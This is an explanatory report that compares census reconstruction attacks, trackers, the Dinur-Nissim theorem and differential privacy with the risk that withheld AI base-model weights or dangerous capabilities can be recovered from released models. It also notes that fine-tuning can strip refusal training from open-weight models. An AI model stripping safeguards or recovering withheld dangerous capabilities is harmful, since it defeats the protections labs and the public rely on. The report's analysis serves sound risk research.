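# What census reconstruction attacks teach about withholding dangerous model weights

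## What do a census agency and an AI lab each hold back, and what do they release?

A census counts everyone who lives in a country and records a few facts about each person, such as age, sex and race. The United States Census Bureau takes one every ten years, publishes the results as tables and keeps the individual answers secret. But someone can combine many published tables, each harmless alone, to work out the confidential answers behind them. This is called a reconstruction attack, and the Bureau changed its methods for the 2020 census after trying one on its own 2010 tables.

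Some AI companies now follow a similar pattern. A lab trains one large model, keeps it on its own computers, and releases other models made from it. Like the Bureau, the lab has to consider what an outsider could work out from all the releases together. The comparison is loose, because every census table is a count of the secret records, whereas a released model may share nearly all of its parent's weights or none of them.

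### Records, tables and Title 13

The Census Bureau withholds its microdata, which has one row per person. A row might hold someone's age, sex, race and the block where they live. The Bureau publishes tables of counts made from these rows. The cell for women aged 30 to 34 in a county, for example, is the number of rows that match. If the Bureau alters nothing, each cell accurately describes the microdata, and a reader who collects enough cells has many facts about the same rows.

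Title 13 of the US Code, the federal census law, requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. Section 9, reproduced on the Bureau's *Title 13* page, forbids staff to use the answers for anything except statistics, or to let anyone but sworn officers and employees examine individual reports. It also forbids any publication from which a reader could identify the data of "any particular establishment or individual". Under section 214, an employee who discloses such data faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Outside researchers can apply for access to confidential data through a standard process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*. Section 9 has no separate rule for a table that identifies nobody by itself but helps to identify somebody when combined with other tables.

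Disclosure avoidance is statisticians' name for the methods that stop published statistics from revealing anyone's answers. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines defines four that recur throughout the census story. Suppression leaves a value out of a table, such as any count below five. Coarsening publishes less detail, such as a state instead of a county or an age range instead of a date of birth. Swapping exchanges some households' records between places before the agency produces the tables. Noise infusion adds random changes to the data or the statistics before publication.

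Suppressing or coarsening a table leaves the published information accurate, while swapping and noise deliberately add errors. The Bureau relied mainly on swapping for the censuses from 1990 to 2010 and on carefully measured noise in 2020. The difference became political, and in June 2026, as Desfontaines recounts, the Commerce Department banned noise from the Bureau's statistical products.

### Weights and the models made from them

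A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Most of the weights are arranged in rectangular grids called matrices, and the model turns a prompt into an answer by multiplying by one matrix after another. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Labs give the public different amounts of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a scale that begins with fully closed models, which outsiders cannot use at all. The next models on the scale are available through an API, an interface for sending requests to the lab's computers, and some labs also let customers fine-tune a model that way. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines "open-weight" more strictly, requiring the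 developer to supply enough for a user to compute the full probability distribution the model assigns to its possible outputs. A user of a closed chat service sees only the text it returns.

In this report, the base model is the original model that a lab keeps back, although researchers often use the phrase for any model that has not yet had its chat training. A derived model is one made from the base, and a release family is all the models released from one base. The six common ways to derive a model treat the base's weights very differently.

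| Method | What the lab does | What becomes of the base's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trains the base further on new examples, free to adjust every weight | Alters them, often only slightly |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | Trains a compact correction and adds it to the weight matrices | Keeps them underneath the correction |
| Distillation | Trains another model on the base's outputs | Imitates the outputs; need not copy any weights |
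| Pruning | Removes weights, or whole parts of the model, that contribute little | Keeps the remainder, unless further training alters it |
| Quantisation | Stores each weight less precisely | Keeps a rounded version |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models of the same shape, often by averaging | Blends them with other models' weights |

Let W be one of the base model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where any entry of ΔW can take any value. LoRA, a low-rank fine-tuning method, requires ΔW to be a product BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 hold 131,072 in total, less than one per cent as many. The released matrix is then the secret matrix plus a highly structured correction, and an attacker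 can try to exploit that structure. A lab can also publish only B and A, but users then need the base model to run them.

Distillation trains a new model, called the student, to imitate the behaviour of the base model, called the teacher. In the most direct form, logit distillation, the student reads a passage and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), whereas ordinary training would show it only the token that actually came next. The student can have fewer layers and narrower matrices, so its weights need not correspond to the teacher's. In a cruder form, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it. Microsoft's Phi models learn partly this way, from synthetic data generated by larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters (roughly, weights), rivals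 much larger models such as GPT-3.5 at reasoning. Microsoft also filtered Phi's web data heavily, so imitation alone does not explain this performance.

People outside the labs also derive many models from public weights. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights. They found a fivefold rise in the use of quantisation and a layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models.

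### Why a lab might keep the weights

The most safety-relevant reason to withhold weights is that a model has a dangerous capability. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its policy on catastrophic risk, rates a model "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to certain scenarios, including one in which people of low or moderate skill carry out complex chemical or biological weapons work. Meta wrote in its safety report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a closed model that does extra reasoning before it answers, that tests without safeguards could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology. With safeguards, Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower" for a chat service that it runs itself.

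A lab that hosts a model can screen requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without these safeguards. The model may still refuse requests because it was trained to, but further training can erode that habit. Meta therefore considers attackers who try clever prompts when it plans for a closed model, and adds attackers who retrain the model when it plans for an open-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) includes training that resists such tampering, and tests of how well it holds, among the safety techniques that developers of open models might report.

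A lab can switch off a closed model, but it can't recall an open one that people have already downloaded. Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026, runs on a home computer with no network connection. The page for its compressed version, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, shows 136,783 downloads in a single month. If Meta deleted the page, those copies would still work. Statistical agencies have the same problem, because they can't take back a table once they have published it.

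AI labs seldom withhold weights only because they are dangerous. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. A year earlier Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta can revise these policies when it likes, whereas the Census Bureau is bound by statute.

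### Three releases from a closed parent

Meta supplies the clearest documented cases. On 5 April 2025 it released the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick but withheld those of a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) puts Behemoth at nearly two trillion parameters, against 400 billion for Maverick and 109 billion for Scout. Meta "codistilled" Maverick from Behemoth during Maverick's first and longest stage of training. It trained Maverick on both soft targets (Behemoth's probabilities for the next word) and hard targets (the word that actually came next), and shifted the balance between them as training went on. Meta also credits Scout's quality to distillation from Behemoth, but gives less detail. It gave no safety reason for holding Behemoth back; the model was still in training.

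Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, is also a distilled model. Its parent, Muse Spark, appeared as a proprietary model on 8 April 2026, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported. Glimmer followed on 10 August, the date of Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). According to Verdict, training began with logit distillation on Muse Spark's outputs, using a data mix similar to the parent's. The next stage used longer and more agent-like material, and the final stage included more distillation and reinforcement learning.

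Meta published Glimmer's weights at full precision, along with two copies quantised to roughly four bits per weight. On an average of 15 benchmarks, the smaller copy lost 1.0 per cent and the larger 0.2 per cent, so this rounding, a form of coarsening, removed very little of the model's capability. Meta tested Glimmer directly in chemistry and biology, but inferred its risk ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from the fact that Glimmer is broadly weaker than its parent model, Muse Spark 1.0.

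Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls it the open-weight version of Muse Spark and says it had additional safety training because its weights would be public. Meta did not name the exact parent model in that announcement or state outright that the two share weights. But in August it had promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), so Muse Spark Open is probably a fine-tuned copy. If so, Meta still holds back the version without the extra safety training, which differs from the public one by one round of fine-tuning. Meta says the open model met its framework's thresholds for release. A stronger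 model, Muse Wonder, remains closed.

OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are open models from labs that also have better closed ones. That alone doesn't show that they are derived models, and we would need evidence about how the labs trained them to tell whether they are.

Many open model families also have no secret parent, because the developer published the base along with everything else. *Witness Overlap* (2026) assembled sixteen such families of language models, ranging from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to models with eight billion parameters, with 160 fine-tuned descendants in total. In that paper, the "base" is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from which the others started, and some bases had already been fine-tuned or distilled. Nobody needs to attack these families, but they are useful to researchers because anyone who tries to compute a base from its descendants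 can check the answer.

### Weight recovery and capability recovery

A lab that releases models derived from an unreleased base model faces two risks, weight recovery and capability recovery. Weight recovery means computing the base model's weights, exactly or nearly, from what the lab has released. This would normally give an attacker the base model's abilities too, since anyone with the weights can run the model. Capability recovery means regaining a withheld ability without obtaining those weights, for example by training a dangerous skill back into a released model.

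The Meta cases differ in this respect. It makes sense to ask whether someone could recover the parent of Muse Spark Open by subtracting the safety training. That question hardly applies to Glimmer or Maverick, because each is many times smaller than its teacher and never had to copy its teacher's weights. A distilled model might still have its teacher's skills, including any the lab wanted to withhold.

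Reconstructing a census agency's microdata corresponds to recovering an AI lab's model weights. Recovering a model's capabilities has no close counterpart in the census case, because the Census Bureau publishes tables so that people can learn what the population is like, and Title 13 does not forbid them from learning it very well.

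## How can harmless statistics add up to the secret records?

A published total is an equation in which several secret numbers add up to a known one. A reader with enough of these equations can solve for the secret numbers using school algebra. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork et al., 2026), a protest against the Commerce Department's ban on noise, gives an example with only four secret numbers.

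### Four employers and five totals

An imaginary county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The government wants to publish employment figures without revealing any one company's headcount, so every total it publishes covers two companies. The post gives no numbers, but suppose the north brewery employs 12 people, the north bottler 5, the south brewery 20 and the south bottler 8.

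| Total | Companies covered | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both companies in North Bend | 17 |
| B | Both companies in South Bend | 28 |
| C | Both breweries | 32 |
| D | Both bottlers | 13 |
| E | Both publicly owned companies (north brewery, south bottler) | 20 |

Adding C and E counts the north brewery's employees twice and those of each southern company once. Subtracting B, the total for the two southern companies, leaves 24, so the north brewery has 12 employees. Subtracting 12 from A, C and E gives 5 for the north bottler, 20 for the south brewery and 8 for the south bottler.

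This calculation never uses D. Anyone who has A, B and C can work out D as A + B − C, so publishing it reveals nothing new. If the government had published only A to D, the north brewery could have had any number of employees from 4 to 17. Adding E reduces those 14 possibilities to one. The risk depends on how many of the statistics are linearly independent, meaning that a reader can't get any of them by adding, subtracting and scaling the others. An agency could publish a hundred more combinations of A, B and C without revealing anything further, and then reveal every company's workforce by publishing one more independent total.

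Dwork and her co-authors conclude that noise can solve the problem but coarsening can't. Their example proves that grouping fails, but rounding is also a kind of coarsening, and it protects the companies better here. With all five totals rounded to the nearest five, the north brewery could have anywhere from 7 to 13 employees. It is harder to tell whether rounding would still protect the companies if the agency published many more totals, but a theorem from 2003 largely answers that question.

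### Subtraction and trackers

The simplest attack is differencing, which means subtracting one total from another that covers one more person. Denning and Schlörer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), imagine an electrical engineering department with only one female professor. If the university publishes the total salary of the department's professors and the total for the men, subtracting the second from the first gives her salary. Sometimes the attacker already knows one of the two numbers. In a county with two breweries, either owner can subtract their own staff count from the published total of brewery workers and learn how many people their competitor employs.

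One defence is to refuse any statistic about a very small group. Designers tried this in the 1970s with early databases that let users type in their own queries. The medical statistician Jan Schlörer found a way round it, which he called a tracker, and *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) extended it into a general attack.

They use an invented college with twelve employees, whose database refuses queries about fewer than two people or more than ten. (Without the upper limit, someone could subtract the total for eleven people from the total for all twelve to get the twelfth person's value.) An attacker knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants to find her salary. The database won't answer a query about female computer science professors. But it will give the total salary of all five women, $90,000, and the total for the four women who are not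 computer science professors, $75,000. Dodd therefore earns $15,000.

That attack requires the attacker to know enough about Dodd to describe her in two parts. A general tracker does not require this. It uses one group, such as the men, to pad any query that covers too few people. The attacker asks for the total salary of everyone who is either male or a female computer science professor, which is $119,000. The same query with "female" in place of "male" gives $90,000. Together, the two queries count Dodd twice and every other employee once. The attacker subtracts the whole payroll, $194,000, and again gets Dodd's salary, $15,000.

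If the database refuses queries about groups of fewer than k people, a general tracker is any group that includes at least 2k people and excludes at least 2k. Denning and colleagues proved that one always exists if the database has at least 4k people who fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. Real populations are usually varied enough. In one medical database, Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Raising k enough to rule out general trackers makes the database much less useful, and other versions of the attack may still work.

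The size rule fails because it checks each query on its own. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton made the same complaint in *Secure Databases* (1979) about the access controls of their day, which had "no notion of a history of information already given out". Francis Chin and Gultekin Özsoyoğlu later designed an "audit expert" that keeps one. As Denning and Schlörer describe it, the program stores a matrix with one column for each person and one row for each independent query it has answered. Before answering a new query, it adds the query to the matrix and checks whether the rows could be combined to give a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which would reveal one person's value. In the brewery county, it would allow D after A, B and C, but refuse E.

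Auditing has its own weaknesses. The audit expert detects only exact disclosure, so it would allow answers that narrowed the north brewery's workforce to 11, 12 or 13. Its refusals also depend on the order of the questions: a user who asked for A, B and E first would get all three and then be refused C. Finding the largest set of statistics that is safe to release is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large database. Denning and colleagues had already concluded in 1979 that a database can't offer both complete secrecy and exact statistics about any group a user chooses. The remaining question was how inexact the statistics have to be.

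### How much error stops reconstruction?

The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim answered this question in 2003 for a very simple database. The database is a list of n secret bits, one for each person, where 1 might mean that the person has a certain disease. An attacker can pick any subset of the people and ask how many of them have a 1. Each answer can be wrong by at most E. The attacker knows E and tries to produce a list that matches the secret one in nearly every place.

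Their theorem has two parts, for two kinds of attacker:

- An attacker who asks about all 2ⁿ possible subsets can reconstruct all but at most 4E of the bits. To prevent this, the error must grow in proportion to n.
- An attacker who asks about only a modest number of random subsets can, with high probability, reconstruct all but about E² of the bits, up to a constant factor. The computation is fast. To prevent this, the error must be at least of the order of √n.

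*Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) gives the modest number of queries as n log² n, the figure in the original proof. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, state the result with a number of queries proportional to n.

The proof of the first part is short. The attacker looks for any list that fits every answer to within E, and at least one exists, because the true list fits. Suppose the attacker's list is wrong about more than 4E people. Some of them have a 0 where the truth is 1, and the rest have a 1 where the truth is 0, so at least one of these two groups has more than 2E members. The attacker asked about every subset, including that group. The true count for the group and the count from the attacker's list differ by more than 2E. But both are within E of the database's answer, so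 they can't differ by more than 2E. This contradiction shows that the attacker's list is wrong about at most 4E people.

If the answers have errors of up to five per cent of n, the attacker gets at least 80 per cent of the bits right. However, a database of just 100 people has about 10³⁰ subsets, so the attack is possible in principle but nobody could carry it out on a real census.

The square root in the second part arises because random errors partly cancel. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about m people, and the attacker checks it against a random subset that contains about half of them. Some mistakes raise the candidate's count and others lower it. In the worst case for the attacker, they mostly cancel and leave a gap of about √m, just as m coin tosses typically produce about √m more of one side than the other. The attacker can reject the candidate if the gap is larger than 2E. With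 enough random queries, at least one is very likely to expose each bad candidate, so any candidate that survives has √m no larger than about 2E, which means it is wrong about at most a constant times E² people.

The attacker can find a surviving candidate quickly by letting each bit take any value from 0 to 1, using linear programming (a standard method for satisfying many linear constraints at once) to fit all the answers, and rounding each value to 0 or 1. If n is 10,000 and E is 5, E² is only 25, so the attacker gets nearly everyone's bit right. If E is 100, which is √n, E² equals n and the theorem guarantees nothing.

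No attack could raise this threshold much with a modest number of queries. Cohen and colleagues explain why with the example of a database that secretly discards a random half of its records and scales up its answers from the other half. Its errors are only slightly larger than √n, yet an attacker can only guess about the people whose records were discarded. The answers may still reveal everything about the remaining half, so, as Cohen and colleagues write, "preventing reconstruction attacks does not mean preserving privacy".

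The theorem applies to any bounded error, so it covers rounding as well as noise. Rounding to the nearest five never changes a count by more than two. With 10,000 people in the database, this error is far below 100, so an attacker with enough rounded counts of random subsets could reconstruct almost all the records.

Statistical agencies don't publish counts of random subsets, but according to Cohen and colleagues, the attack also works with counts of people who share several characteristics, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. Much of a census consists of tables of such counts. Simple histograms are less vulnerable to the attack, and an agency can protect them with much less error than √n. But the fast attack can succeed even if only three quarters of the answers are accurate.

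*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) correctly objects that the theorem does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed, because many different databases may fit the same statistics. Totals A to D are a small example. The theorem covers cases where an attacker has enough statistics of the right kind, and finding out whether an agency has published that many requires examining its tables.

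Researchers have carried out this attack on a commercial system. They used linear programming to reconstruct data from Diffix, which was built to answer statistical queries privately with less noise than the theory calls for. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) followed this with simulations that varied the number of queries from 50 to 2,950 and the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 20. As the theory predicts, accuracy depended on the amount of noise, the number of queries and the size of the database. The original attack on Diffix was demanding in one respect, because the attacker needed a complete list of the clients' ID numbers beforehand.

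### A limit on what one record can change

Defeating one attack doesn't guarantee safety against the next. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a condition that limits every possible attack at once, now known as differential privacy. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, give the current version. Let M be a method for producing statistics that involves some randomness, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible published results,

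Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The pair can be taken in either order, so adding or removing one person can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely, or less than 1/e^ε times as likely. The number ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. If ε is zero, the data can't affect the results at all, so the statistics are useless. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Alice's record is in the data, and knows everyone else's record. After seeing the results, the attacker can be at most 52 per cent sure that she is in it if ε is 0.1, and 73 per cent sure if ε is 1. If ε is 10, the limit is 99.995 per cent, which gives her almost no protection. Mathematics alone can't determine the right value. Dwork and colleagues treat ε as a policy choice, and the Census Bureau had to choose a value for 2020.

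For a simple count, an agency can meet the condition by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve whose height falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit away from zero. One extra person raises the true count by at most one, which shifts the curve by at most one unit, so the probability of publishing any given number changes by at most a factor of e^ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 2.8 when ε is 0.5, whether the true count is 50 or five million.

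Other statistics need noise in proportion to their sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record can change the answer. A single very rich resident could greatly change a county's total income, so a statistician might first cap how much each person can contribute, which Desfontaines calls contribution bounding.

Rounding by itself can't meet the condition. If an agency rounds to the nearest five, it always publishes a true count of 17 as 15, and adding one person always changes the published count to 20. The probability of publishing 20 goes from zero to one, which violates the condition for every value of ε. Dwork and colleagues point out that a method without randomness can be differentially private only if it publishes the same thing whatever the data.

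### Spending a privacy-loss budget

Adding noise to a count wouldn't help much if users could keep asking for the same count. Someone who got it 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and make the typical error ten times smaller. Differential privacy accounts for this through composition, which adds up the privacy losses (ε) from separate releases. If an agency produces two releases with independent noise, the probability of seeing both results is the product of the separate probabilities. One person's data can change the first probability by at most a factor of e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it can change the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂).

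Suppose an agency sets a total privacy-loss budget of 1 for a census and divides it among four tables. Each person falls into exactly one cell of each table, so a table's share covers all its cells.

| Table | Share of budget (ε) | Standard deviation of noise in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| Population by county | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Population by age | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Population by race | 0.2 | 7.1 |
| Population by household size | 0.1 | 14.1 |

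Across all four tables, one person's record can make any combination of results at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. If the agency later publishes a fifth table with an ε of 0.5, the total ε rises to 1.5 and the factor to about 4.5. The agency can't recover budget from the first four tables, because readers already have them. To stay within its original limit, it would have had to reserve some of the budget for the fifth table at the start and accept more noise in the others.

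The sum of the privacy losses still limits the total loss if users choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, as long as the agency stops before the total exceeds the budget. This also applies across organisations. If two hospitals with some of the same patients each publish results with a privacy loss of ε, a patient of both has a combined loss of at most 2ε, even if neither hospital knows what the other has published. The old rule about minimum group sizes did not limit what several results could reveal together, since two permitted totals could be enough to work out someone's salary.

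More statistics therefore require more noise in each one. Dinur and Nissim also showed that noise of about √t is enough to answer t queries privately, under a slightly looser definition than the one above. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* considers this positive result as important as the attack. When t is close to n, the noise needed is about √n, which is also the level at which the fast attack stops working. An agency that fixes its list of tables in advance can also fix the amount of noise.

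### Why later processing cannot undo it

A differentially private release stays private whatever anyone does with it. Suppose an attacker runs the published tables through a program, perhaps with a voter register and some random choices, and the program outputs that Alice has lung disease. For any given random choices, the program produces that output for a particular set of possible tables. Differential privacy limits how much Alice's record can raise the probability that the published tables fall in that set, to a factor of at most e^ε. The same limit holds after averaging over the random choices, so her record can't make the output more than e^ε times as likely.

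This argument holds regardless of computing power or new sources of outside data. For the same reason, the agency can replace a negative count with zero or adjust the tables so that their totals agree without weakening privacy, as long as nobody goes back to the confidential records. Using those records again would be a new release and would consume more of the privacy budget.

### What the definition leaves unprotected

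Differential privacy limits how much published results can reveal about one record, and the strength of that limit depends on the chosen ε. It also assumes that whoever holds the data is trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against theft of the original file. NIST, the US standards agency, published guidelines for judging claims about differential privacy. They give the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible, which is more than differential privacy guarantees.

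Groups get less protection than individuals. A household of four has a privacy loss of up to 4ε because all four records can affect the results. In the brewery county, if the government treated each worker as one record and set ε at 0.5, the north brewery's 12 workers would together have a loss of up to 6, so some results could become about 400 times as likely. To hide the size of a company, the agency has to count the whole company as one record and add much more noise.

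Differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about someone from facts about the population. Dwork (2011) imagines a smoker named Mary, whose insurance premiums go up after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study has harmed her, but her premiums would have gone up whether or not her record was in it. Preventing that harm would mean suppressing the finding, which is the reason for doing the study. The finding also leads Mary to join a programme to help her stop smoking.

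## What did the Census Bureau find when it attacked its own 2010 tables?

Researchers at the US Census Bureau used published tables to rebuild a record for each of the 308.7 million people in the 2010 census. They could prove that 97 million of these records matched rows in the confidential file behind the tables, with most adults' ages given as ranges. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment.

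The rebuilt records had no names, and the Bureau had already swapped some households before it made the tables. Rebuilding the file therefore doesn't by itself reveal what a real person told the census, and researchers still disagree about how much the experiment revealed about real people's answers.

### One file, two sets of rules

The Bureau had two versions of the 2010 answers. The original file held people's answers after routine corrections. Every 2010 publication came from the swapped file. To make it, the Bureau swapped pairs of households with the same number of people and the same number of adults. Almost any household could be chosen, but the Bureau was more likely to pick those in thinly populated blocks and those with a member whose race was unique in the block.

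When the Bureau published individual records from the swapped file, it took further precautions. It released only a 10 per cent sample, identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people, and named no group with fewer than 10,000 members nationwide. The tables, by contrast, covered everybody and went down to the census block, which can have a single resident. The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables, on the assumption that totals were safer to publish than individual records.

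If someone can turn the tables back into records, these two policies contradict each other, because the Bureau has in effect published a file that its own rules barred it from releasing.

### From tables back to records

Part of the reconstruction needs no mathematics. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) gives the 2010 counts of men aged 25 to 29 in one Wyoming block: nine white non-Hispanic men, three white Hispanic men and one Asian man. (The census asks about Hispanic ethnicity separately from race.) Anyone can write these counts out as thirteen rows, one for each man.

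Reconstruction gets harder when different tables describe the same people in different ways. Suppose a block has two girls. One table counts girls by single year of age and shows a 6-year-old and an 8-year-old. Another counts them by race but groups their ages, and shows one white girl and one Black girl aged 5 to 9. The white girl could be either 6 or 8, so two sets of records fit. If a table for the surrounding tract, an area made up of many blocks, shows no Black girls aged 6, then the Black girl in the block must be 8 and the white girl must be 6.

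Abowd and colleagues had a computer do this kind of reasoning for the whole country. They allowed for two sexes, 111 ages (from 0 to 110) and 126 combinations of race and ethnicity, which makes 27,972 possible types of resident in each block. The unknowns are the numbers of residents of each type. Like the brewery totals, the published counts form a system of equations:

Ax = c.

Here x is the list of unknowns and c is the list of published counts. Each row of the matrix A represents one count, with a 1 for every type of resident the count includes and a 0 for every other type. The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, 18 for blocks and 16 for tracts. Every number in the solution had to be a whole number, zero or more, which makes this an integer program. The team solved it one tract at a time with Gurobi, a commercial package.

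The system has fewer equations than unknowns, so ordinary algebra leaves many solutions. Ruling out fractions and negative numbers removes most of them. If a table shows no Asian residents in a block, for example, every unknown for an Asian resident there must be zero. Small blocks have so many zeros in their tables that often only one solution is left. Where several solutions remained, Gurobi returned an arbitrary one.

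### How an attacker can tell that the records are right

A solution is of little use to an attacker who can't tell whether it is the right one. The team therefore ran another integer program for each block to find the solution that differed most from the first. To measure the difference, they added up the gaps between the two solutions in the number of residents of each type, then divided by twice the block's population. They doubled the population because changing one record lowers the count for one type and raises it for another. The result, as a percentage, is the block's solution variability.

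In the block with the two girls, the tables for the block alone allow two solutions. They differ by one person in each of four types: white girls aged 6, white girls aged 8, Black girls aged 6 and Black girls aged 8. Four divided by twenty gives a solution variability of 20 per cent, so up to two of the ten records could be wrong. Once the attacker adds the tract table, only one solution remains and the solution variability is zero. The swapped file also fits the tables, so the reconstructed records must be identical to those in it, which an attacker can prove using public data alone.

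Solution variability was zero in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, which had 97.2 million residents, meaning that only one set of records fit the published tables for each block. These results use single years of age up to 21, ranges of two to five years up to 84, and one group for everyone older. The block tables gave the exact number of males and females in each of these age groups, so an attacker only had to match a race and ethnicity to each person. Nationally, no more than 20.1 per cent of the records could contain any error, whichever solution an attacker found.

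The smallest blocks were by far the most exposed:

| Residents in block | People in such blocks (millions) | Share living where only one solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 8.1 | 99.3% |
| 10–49 | 67.6 | 71.6% |
| 50–99 | 69.1 | 31.1% |
| 100–249 | 80.0 | 11.4% |
| 250–499 | 42.9 | 2.7% |
| 500–999 | 27.0 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 or more | 14.0 | 1.2% |

Extra tables can only reduce the number of solutions, as the fifth total did in the brewery county. In an earlier version of the attack, which left out two tables about race, solution variability was zero for 82.9 million people. Adding those tables raised the number of people with zero solution variability by 14.3 million.

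The proof applies only to the swapped file. When the team checked their reconstruction against the confidential data, 95.2 per cent of the records matched the swapped file and 91.9 per cent matched the original. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the figures were 99.9 per cent and 74 per cent. An attacker could therefore be certain of having the swapped records for one of these blocks and still be wrong about a quarter of the people who really lived there.

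### Attaching names

An attacker also needs a list of named people to re-identify anyone. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* explains that matching records to people has its own success rate, which can be low even if the records are accurate.

Abowd and colleagues imagined an attacker who has a list of people's names, addresses, sexes and ages and wants to learn their race and ethnicity. The attacker looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age as someone on the list, and copies over the race and ethnicity. The team tried this with two lists. The first came from four commercial databases that the Bureau had bought around 2010, and it was poor. Only 37 per cent of its usable entries matched the census on block, sex and age group. The second came from the census itself, without race and ethnicity, and represented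 an attacker with excellent information. The team then checked the results against the original file.

The Bureau had been reporting earlier results since 2018, when it decided, based on the reconstruction alone, to use differential privacy for the next census. In 2021 Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, gave more details in a court declaration. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) reports that 46.48 per cent of the reconstructed records matched someone in the original data on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. The Bureau had re-identified about 52 million people, or 16.85 per cent of the population, using commercial data. Muralidhar reports that it re-identified 179 million, or 58 per cent, when it used names from the census itself.

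Nearly all of the difference between the newer study's 91.9 per cent and the earlier 46.48 per cent comes from accepting the right age group instead of the exact age. When exact age is required, the newer reconstruction matches the original file for 46.6 per cent of people.

These averages don't show whether the tables exposed anybody, because most people have the same race and ethnicity as most of their neighbours, and an attacker could often guess correctly without any reconstruction. Abowd and colleagues asked whether an attacker could have inferred someone's answer just as well if the tables had left that person out. They call this leave-one-out reasoning, and it follows the same logic as Dwork's example of Mary the smoker.

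They illustrate it with an imaginary block of twenty men. Twelve are white and non-Hispanic, five are Black and non-Hispanic, one is Asian, one is Black and Hispanic, and one is white and Hispanic. The white Hispanic man is 21 and everyone else is 20. Someone who always guesses the most common race and ethnicity in the block will be wrong about him. Someone who guesses in proportion to the block's make-up has a one in twenty chance of being right. But the reconstruction includes only one 21-year-old, so an attacker who knows the man's age will get his race and ethnicity right every time. Without his census form, the tables would include no 21-year-old to match him with.

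In the blocks with zero solution variability, 3.4 million people were each the only person of their sex and age group in the block and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. Using the list from the census, the attack linked 2.42 million of them to a reconstructed record and was right about 2.30 million, or 95 per cent. Using the commercial list, it linked 587,000 and was right about 560,000. The 95 per cent accuracy applies only to the people the attack could link. Even with the census list, it could not link about a million of the 3.4 million.

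### Would guessing work just as well?

Ruggles and Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, objected in 2021 that the Bureau had never compared its attack with guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people whose ages and sexes followed the national pattern. They then guessed combinations of age and sex at random, and 52.6 per cent of the guesses matched someone in the block. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right for 77.8 per cent of people. Multiplying the two gives 40.9 per cent, which isn't far below the 46.48 per cent the Bureau achieved with its equations.

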